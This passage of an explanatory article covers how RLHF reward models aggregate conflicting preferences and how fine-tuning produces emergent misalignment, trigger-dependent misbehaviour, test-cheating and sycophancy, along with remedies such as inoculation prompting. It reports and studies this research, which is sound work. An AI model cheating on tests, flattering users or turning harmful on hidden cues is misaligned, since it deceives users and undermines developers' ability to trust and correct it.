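average of r(y) under π − λ · Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting model, and λ sets the penalty for moving away. The best policy is

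π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into λ log Z minus λ times the divergence between π and π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is lowest, at zero, when π = π*.

With the 60/40 split, the formula gives these probabilities for the more popular answer:

| Penalty λ | Starting model gives it 50% | Starting model gives it 60% |
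|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.9% |

A model trained with log loss to imitate people's choices would stay at 60%, because that loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those choices. Training for high scores moves probability towards the highest-scoring answer, and dividing the scores by a small λ turns even a slight difference between them into near certainty. Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in combining the raters' preferences can grow in the same way.

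This concentration is useful when everyone wants the same thing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that RLHF improves expected performance when its target is stable and well defined. When goals vary, training towards one fixed weighting of them narrows the range of answers that would suit other weightings.

### Why the reward model ranks answers by Borda count

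Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model combines conflicting preferences by ranking answers according to their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. This is equivalent to an old voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

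The theorem assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Under these assumptions, one answer gets a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The proof looks at the slope of the loss with respect to one answer's score. This slope is proportional to

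Σ [predicted share preferring a to c − actual share preferring a to c],

where the sum runs over all other answers c. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda count. Since raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate, answers with higher Borda counts must have higher scores.

Suppose half the raters rank four answers A, C, D, B and the other half rank them B, C, D, A.

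| Answer | Points from first half | Points from second half | Total | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 0.53 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% | −0.53 |

C wins although it is nobody's first choice. No set of four scores fits every pairwise comparison, so the scores are also a compromise. They predict that 63% of raters prefer C to A, when only half do, and that 74% prefer C to D, when all of them do.

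If the starting model gives each answer a probability of 25% and λ is 0.1, the trained model produces C 99% of the time. A model that imitated each rater's favourite answer would split all its probability between A and B. Unlike the 12-degree turn into the obstacle, C is an answer every rater finds fairly good.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this rule could help explain why chatbots often sound like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. That is a prediction from the theorem, and other parts of training could produce the same tone.

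### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The assumption about sampling matters because an answer's Borda count depends on what raters compare it with. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on these comparisons favours red, although three of the five prefer blue.

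Whether red or blue wins depends on how often green appears in the comparisons, even though nobody ranks green first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Everyone prefers red to green, but only three of the five people prefer blue to green, so comparisons with green help red more than blue. If red and blue appear equally often, red wins only when green makes up more than a fifth of the colours drawn for comparison.

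Language models make this problem more likely because they can express the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of other answers, so the result partly depends on how many paraphrases the developers happened to sample.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Every 60/40 split then becomes 100/0, and the reward model ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Blue beats both of the other answers, so it ranks first. The majority's choice replaces the compromise, and the data no longer show how large the minority was.

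Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. This is a well-known weakness of Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the result to reward models. If the three supporters of blue pretend to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 points and green rises to 5, so blue wins with 6.

The theorem only approximately describes real reward models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the theorem requires unrestricted reward functions, whereas the scores in a real network share parameters. A reward model with limited capacity can therefore compromise between different answers and between different prompts, as well as between raters.

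### A mild majority and a minority with much at stake

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students. For a minority, that information could determine whether they can afford college.

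Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 20. The average effect is −0.8 + 4 = +3.2, so mentioning it is better on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer with the grant 1.39 points lower. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time and λ is 0.1, the trained model mentions it about once in a million responses.

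A network trained with squared error on numerical ratings of benefit would learn the average rating, which is higher for the answer that mentions the grant. Reward models differ because they follow Borda count, which effectively replaces each person's rating of an answer with its rank among the alternatives. A person who would lose everything counts no more than one who would be slightly annoyed, if they rank the answers the same way. This can also limit the influence of people with extreme preferences, which would be great under a rule that followed average benefit.

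The two rules can disagree even when the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers:

| Answer | Benefit | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Most people prefer a to b, and a's average benefit is more than twice b's. But people choose b over c more often than they choose a over c, so the reward model ranks b first.

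The reward model does generally rank answers by average benefit if people's benefits differ from the average by random amounts with the same distribution for every answer. Small, unsystematic disagreements about quality may roughly meet this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because the benefit of the answer that mentions the grant varies far more from person to person than the benefit of the other answer.

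No training method can fix the problem in general using comparisons alone. Suppose half of a population gains 3 from switching to a new answer and half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gains 1 and half loses 3, for an average loss of 1. If people always choose the answer that benefits them more, both populations split 50/50, and no method can tell from the votes which population would gain on average from switching.

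How long raters take to choose gives extra information about the strength of their preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of decision-making, this information makes it possible to recover the population's average preference, even when the raters are anonymous.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

The instructions that raters follow can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. If someone asks how to commit a crime, the two instructions can lead to opposite choices.

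Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels, and on both together. In the original data, harmful requests mostly had harmlessness labels and ordinary ones had helpfulness labels, so the reward model could predict from the prompt which instruction applied. To remove this cue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so the new labels were noisy.

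They tested the reward models on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with one safe and one unsafe answer. The second measure below is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people judged more helpful on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
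|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both labels performed between the two specialized ones. It kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the unsafe answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness.

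The last four rows show the researchers' remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the categorical version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. A helpful but harmful answer should get a wide spread, because some labels count for it and others against it.

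Predicting a spread reduced the number of unsafe choices only when combined with cautious scoring, which ranks each answer by a value near the bottom of its predicted range, the 1st percentile. This penalizes answers on which the labels conflict. With cautious scoring, the categorical version scored the unsafe answer higher on 13.4% of prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

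The spread also helped to detect hidden context. In the categorical models, the answers themselves accounted for 63% of the variation in predicted scores with helpfulness labels, 53% with harmlessness labels and 41% with both. The researchers did not train chatbots on the reward models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a finished chatbot would give unsafe answers.

### How much average benefit RLHF can lose

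Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far RLHF can fall short of the policy with the highest average benefit. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. The distortion of a training method is

highest achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves,

for the population on which this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method could lose half of the achievable benefit.

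They assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. Write

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If there are many possible answers and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D, even with unlimited comparisons. If a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

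The reason is again that votes can hide large differences in benefit. Suppose 2.3% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all other answers 0. The remaining 97.7% give the special answer 0 and each other answer 0.01. At β = 4.6, the minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. Votes on every pair of answers then split 50/50. The special answer has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from these votes.

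More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because someone who always picks the better of two answers gives no information about how much better it is. Choosing almost at random would show that the two are nearly equal.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound D. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in pairwise votes on average, without using a reward model. In the colour example it always picks blue, which beats both alternatives. In the example with four answers, any mixture of A, B and C qualifies, but D is excluded because it loses to C. Nash learning can therefore produce a mixture, but it doesn't guarantee a minority any share.

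| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |

At β = 4.6, Nash learning guarantees 43% of the highest achievable average utility, while RLHF guarantees 18% if its policy isn't constrained to stay near the reference model. These guarantees are for the worst-case population, so either method may do much better on a typical one.

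RLHF can do worse when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, because the comparisons may involve answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose 98% of the answers in the comparisons are c, and the rest are a or b. 5% of people give b a utility of 1 and the others 0, while 95% give c a utility of 1, a 0.2 and b 0. Both a and b are mostly compared with c. At β = 4.6, b beats c 5.9% of the time and a beats c only 4.8% of the time, so b gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never says c, training mostly chooses between a and b, and it picks b even though b has an average utility of 0.05 and a has 0.19.

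Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, a condition that would rule out this example. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is mainly about which conditions are realistic.

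### Guarantees for groups

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the bound D to every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method is given each user's group memberships and can give different users different answers. It compares each group's average utility with that of the best single policy for the group.

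Suppose half of all users want only answer 1 and half want only answer 2. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that receives each user's type as input can give everyone their preferred answer and reach 1.

Training a separate policy for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap. But a person who belongs to several groups can receive only one policy, and training one for every combination of groups could require up to 1,024 policies for ten groups. The method instead keeps a policy for each group and combines those that apply to a given user. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups require more.

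One test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which means it received about 93% of the benefit available from its best single policy instead of 78%. The gain depends on groups whose members have similar preferences. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case bound remains D.

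### Keeping several reward models

Another approach preserves disagreement among raters without using information about who they are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models, each with a weight. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer.

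In the example with four answers, we can use two equally weighted reward models, one that ranks the answers A, C, D, B and one that ranks them B, C, D, A. Together they match all the pairwise shares, which no single reward model could do. Even for a larger population, the number of reward models only has to grow in proportion to 1/ε to reach an average squared error of ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers train one model at a time, each on the error that the previous ones left. Their collections had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model.

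A calibrated collection may not match the actual types of people in the population. If half the raters ranked the answers A, B, C, D and half ranked them C, D, B, A, every pairwise share would be the same as before, but C would be the favourite of half the raters instead of none. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that rankings of at least three answers are needed to identify such types.

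Each reward model in the collection trains a separate policy. A service can show users answers from several policies, let each user choose one, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice preserves variety across many responses, but a user may get an answer from a policy that suits someone else.

### Is the disagreement real?

All these methods assume that raters' choices express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a view on the spot that depends on the wording. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

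Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which someone had rated an identical exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases.

In a second dataset, on the harmfulness of prompts, less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so their inconsistency didn't average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A method that reproduced every rater's choices would also reproduce these errors. But removing inconsistent raters also removes many of the more permissive judgments, some of which may be sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better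 reward models.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) present evidence that disagreement can be meaningful. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to 107 locally relevant questions were acceptable. Three people judged three answers to each question, and for 79% of the questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. For example, the country's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

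The 79% figure is weak evidence by itself. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are more informative, since they show that picking a single winner would discard some answers based on coherent local or cultural views.

### One assistant for many people

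The same study also gives some support to compromise, because all but one of the 107 prompts had at least one answer that a majority found acceptable. A shared assistant often has to give everyone the same answer, for instance when it writes a public notice or applies a common safety rule. An answer that most people can accept may then be better than one that some love and others reject. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe this as the appeal of Borda count, which favours broad acceptability, but they also give the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

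In the example with four answers, always choosing A gives half the raters their favourite and the other half their last choice. Choosing A or B at random gives each rater their last choice half the time. Always choosing C gives everyone their second choice. If people value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.8 and their last at 0, C has an average value of 0.8, while A, B or a random choice between them has 0.5. If they value their second choice at only 0.3, C is worse. Raters would give the same answers in pairwise comparisons in both cases, so the reward model scores C highest either way.

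## Blended behaviour or behaviour that depends on context

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it how to behave. When the examples call for different behaviours, a model that switches between them gets a lower log loss than one that blends them. If something in the prompt predicts which behaviour comes next, the model can learn to use that cue to choose between them. But many models can fit the same examples equally well, and they may behave very differently on prompts unlike the examples.

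### Curt and warm answers

Suppose half the answers in a fine-tuning set are curt and half are warm, with the styles assigned at random. After training, the model could give moderately warm answers, pick a style at random each time, switch styles on a cue in the prompt, or always use the same style.

The table below compares these outcomes by sorting answers into three types (curt, moderately warm and warm) and counting only the loss from predicting the type. Every answer in the data is either curt or warm, so a model that gives moderately warm answers 98% of the time and each of the other types 1% of the time has a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.61, on every example. In the last column, the developers have added the word "brief" to the prompt of every curt example.

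| Behaviour | Average loss, no cue | Average loss, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately warm 98% of the time | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Curt 99% of the time, otherwise warm | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Curt or warm at random, 50% each | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follows the cue 99% of the time | Not possible | 0.01 |

Blending the behaviours gives the highest loss, whether or not the model has a reliable cue to which one applies. Without a cue, the loss is lowest when the model switches randomly between the behaviours at the rates they occur in the training data, which is frequency matching again. If there is a reliable cue, using it to choose the behaviour gives a much lower loss than switching randomly.

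A model could also blend the styles by choosing a new one for each sentence. Over five sentences, this would give a total loss of 5 × 0.693 = 3.47, compared with 0.693 for choosing one style and keeping it throughout. The opening words of an answer indicate which style the rest will use, so a well-trained model should keep each answer consistent.

Most cues are only partly reliable. If 90% of the answers to distressed users are warm and 90% of the answers to everyone else are curt, the lowest possible loss is 0.33. A model that reaches this loss gives distressed users a warm answer 90% of the time.

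### What reward changes

Under reinforcement learning, the model has no target answers to match. The average reward of a random mixture is the average of the two styles' scores, so mixing never earns more than always using the higher-scoring style. Suppose the starting model is curt 45% of the time, moderately warm 10% and warm 45%. With the policy formula from the section on reward models and a penalty λ of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, training gives:

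| Scores | Curt | Moderately warm | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Warm higher by 0.5 | 1% | Under 1% | 99% |
| Moderately warm higher by 0.5 | 3% | 94% | 3% |

Training on reward can produce blended behaviour that imitation training would penalize, if raters disagree about the extremes but all find the middle acceptable. If raters instead prefer warm answers for distressed users and curt ones for everyone else, and the reward model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, training favours changing tone to suit the prompt.

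### Two languages in one training set

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with languages instead of tones. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, and then tested it on ordinary chat prompts. About 60% of its answers were in Spanish and about 40% in French, fairly close to the even split in training.

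They then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. The new model reliably answered in French on chat prompts without that instruction. When they labelled the French examples instead, the model answered in Spanish.

Log loss explains part of this result. Only the Spanish examples included the instruction, so the model could identify the French ones by its absence, and the test prompts lacked it too. But because all the training examples were maths problems, a model would have fitted them just as well if, without the instruction, it answered maths in French and everything else in English.

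### Several solutions with the same loss

A simple example shows how training can lead to one of several solutions that fit equally well. Let a model's tendency to behave badly be u + vx, where x is 1 when the user asks for code and 0 otherwise. Here u is a general tendency, and v is an extra tendency that applies only to code. Suppose every training example contains bad code, so x and the target are always 1.

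Any u and v that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. With u = 0 and v = 1, the model behaves badly only when coding. With u = 1 and v = 0, it behaves badly everywhere. The average loss is zero in both cases, so it doesn't determine what the model does outside coding.

If gradient descent on squared error starts with both parameters at zero, their slopes are always equal, so training stops at u = v = 0.5. The model then behaves half as badly in other contexts as it does in code, although no example had this as its target. The split between u and v depends on how strongly the network represents the context. If x is 0.5 for code, u ends at 0.8, compared with 0.2 if x is 2.

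Real language models can show a similar spillover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful in ways the developers did not intend. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks, so it had learned both a general tendency towards misalignment and one tied to context.

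Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention a survey in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* in which experts found the result highly unexpected. The training examples don't have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment by training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on popular tastes had no such effect.

A model can learn a broad change even when a narrow one fits the data. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in later work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in the model's internal representations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. One reason may be that the broad solution is more "stable", an idea for which Tan and colleagues cite Turner's group. The broad change also takes little capacity. In *Convergent Linear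 Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied it with minimal trainable additions to nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model.

One possible reason follows from the small model. If pretraining has given the network a strong representation of malicious characters in general, but a weak one of characters who are malicious only when coding, gradient descent will mostly change the general tendency.

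Changing the path of training may not be enough to avoid this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss. However, the original model's internal activity on particular questions partly predicted how misaligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

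### Mixing in good examples

In the small model, good examples from other contexts have x = 0 and a target of 0, so adding them leaves u = 0 and v = 1 as the only solution with zero loss. Any proportion of good examples is enough if training reaches the minimum. The model then loses its general tendency to behave badly, but it still behaves badly when coding.

Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers in different proportions, then tested them on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Some tests added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

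| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, any mix up to 90% insecure code | At most 0.4% | At most 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even 10% good data almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts. But prompts in the Python format still brought out harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, so the format controlled when the model misbehaved without limiting the misbehaviour to insecure code.

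The cue can also be a topic. In another test, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

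Training on good examples after the bad ones reduced misalignment more than the small model predicts. In that model, examples with x = 0 can't change v, so the extra tendency in code would remain at 0.5. In GPT-4o, training on 10,000 helpful chat answers reduced misalignment to 0.41% even with the Python format, though this was still about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts. The network evidently doesn't keep coding and chat fully separate.

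More misalignment remained in a more realistic case. Anthropic researchers trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Inoculation prompting

Mixing in good examples shows the model where not to misbehave. Inoculation prompting instead means adding a request for the bad behaviour to the bad examples during training, then leaving the request out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who described it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

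The language experiment was a simple case, because half the examples had no instruction. In a harder test, Tan and colleagues wrote every training answer in Spanish and in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, so the model had no examples without the instruction to learn from. On prompts without the instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they trained with "You always capitalize your responses" instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

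Wichers and colleagues explain such results by how much is left to learn. Suppose training pushes a trait to level t, and the instruction already brings the untrained model to level s. Then

change on ordinary prompts = k · (t − s),

where k is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the model starts at a brevity of 20 out of 100 and the training answers have a brevity of 80. Ordinary training raises the model to 80. If the instruction already produces a brevity of 70 and k is 1, brevity on ordinary prompts rises only to 30. An instruction that produces 90 would lower it to 10.

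In one test, GPT-4.1 mini was trained on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training but hardly any briefer. The method failed to separate the traits when the answers were both empathetic and playful. An instruction to be playful kept the model from learning playfulness but also blocked most of the empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Across eight traits and four combinations of answers and instructions, k was close to 1.

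Wichers and colleagues also tried inoculation on four practical problems: code that cheats by passing only the visible test, ratings that rely on a misleading clue, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxic replies. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four. In the coding test, every training example was a cheating solution, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. Instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

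*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation with a strong instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

Inoculation prompting works less well when a model has to replace a bad behaviour with a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that the method rarely taught models to correct users' false claims. Small changes in the prompt's wording can also matter. In Wichers and colleagues' test on wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

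### Does the instruction work as a cue?

The instruction could act as a cue, so that training ties the bad behaviour to prompts containing that instruction. It could also produce the behaviour from the start, leaving training little to change.

The small model allows for both if it has a third parameter, p, which counts only when the instruction is present. If p starts at zero, as it would for an irrelevant sentence, training divides the change equally among the three parameters. The general tendency u then ends at 0.33 instead of 0.5, because the sentence serves as a cue. If the instruction already produces most of the bad behaviour, so that p starts at 0.8, only 0.2 is left to learn and u ends at 0.07.

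Tan and colleagues' controls support the second explanation. In models trained on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it. In another test, they first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, so the words matter less than the behaviour they produce. But a matching test with "Alice" and capital letters gave a weaker result.

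Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found more evidence that training prompts can act as cues. They repeated seven experiments from the two teams and added irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", to the training prompts. In most of the experiments, at least one such sentence weakened some of the trained traits when it was missing from the prompt. They then replaced the fixed inoculation instruction with many rewordings, which makes a weaker cue. This usually restored the wanted traits, but it often restored the unwanted ones too.

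The two accounts differ most on the experiment with pairs of traits. Wichers and colleagues' k of nearly 1 means almost none of the change stayed tied to the instruction, whereas Riché and Warncke found strong suppression even from irrelevant sentences. They used a different model and about six times as many examples, and they saw more suppression as the dataset grew. Their results mostly come from single training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

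The behaviour often reappears when the test prompt includes the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as those examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did so on prompts without it. With the instruction, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona in some models, so a cue can work through shared words even when it means the opposite.

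Inoculation therefore partly supports the cue-based account. The language experiment and the triggers fit it well, but cues can't easily explain why a relevant instruction works when a placebo doesn't.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the instruction was restored after training, the model gave misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the instruction. This fits the idea that the model has less to learn when the instruction alone already makes it give the training answers.

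In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in this setting. Mallen, a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, points out that general instructions work well in reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning on fixed examples needs instructions that describe the specific misbehaviour.

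### Cues that nobody intended

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can't both refuse a request and fulfil it, so it has to learn when to do each. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models often learn this from accidental features of the prompts. The paper studies Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data.

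Tülu 3 gave curt answers like those in the thought experiment. Its training data include information-extraction tasks with headings such as "Context:" and answers such as "YES". When the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in that style, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, changed little.

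Another collection teaches Tülu 3 to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of the questions have the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the answers deny the claim in the question. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same form too, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had fitted its training examples, but nothing in them showed that the form of the question was the wrong cue.

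Murray and colleagues tested the cause by retraining the model on different data. Removing the questions with false claims, or adding questions with true claims and correct answers, made the model less likely to deny true claims. All versions still rejected over 90% of false claims. With the added examples, denying claims regardless of their truth increased the loss, so the lowest loss required answers that depended on whether the claim was true.

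Later reinforcement learning doesn't always remove such habits. Many of Tülu 3's maths examples with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, have answers that use a Python algebra tool. Even after reinforcement learning on maths, adding LaTeX to other maths problems increased the model's use of the tool by 50%. The model can't run the tool, so it invented the output, which was often wrong.

### When written principles conflict

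Companies also produce training signals from documents they write, called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. If two principles require different answers to the same request, the training signal can be inconsistent. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports a finding by Buyl and colleagues that in a large portion of the data used for alignment training, the principles either disagree or don't settle which answer is better. Whoever labels the example then has to decide, which creates the same problem as training on mixed ratings from people who disagree.

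Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and an automated process scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

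Models from different companies could disagree because their developers want different things. The five OpenAI models are more informative because they share a published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, itself one of the five, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification. All five OpenAI answers failed or were ambiguous on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the five models strongly disagreed. In some cases no answer could comply. For example, helping with possibly dangerous research broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

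In other cases, the specification allowed very different answers. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing. Both kinds of refusal complied, so the specification didn't determine how helpful a refusal should be.

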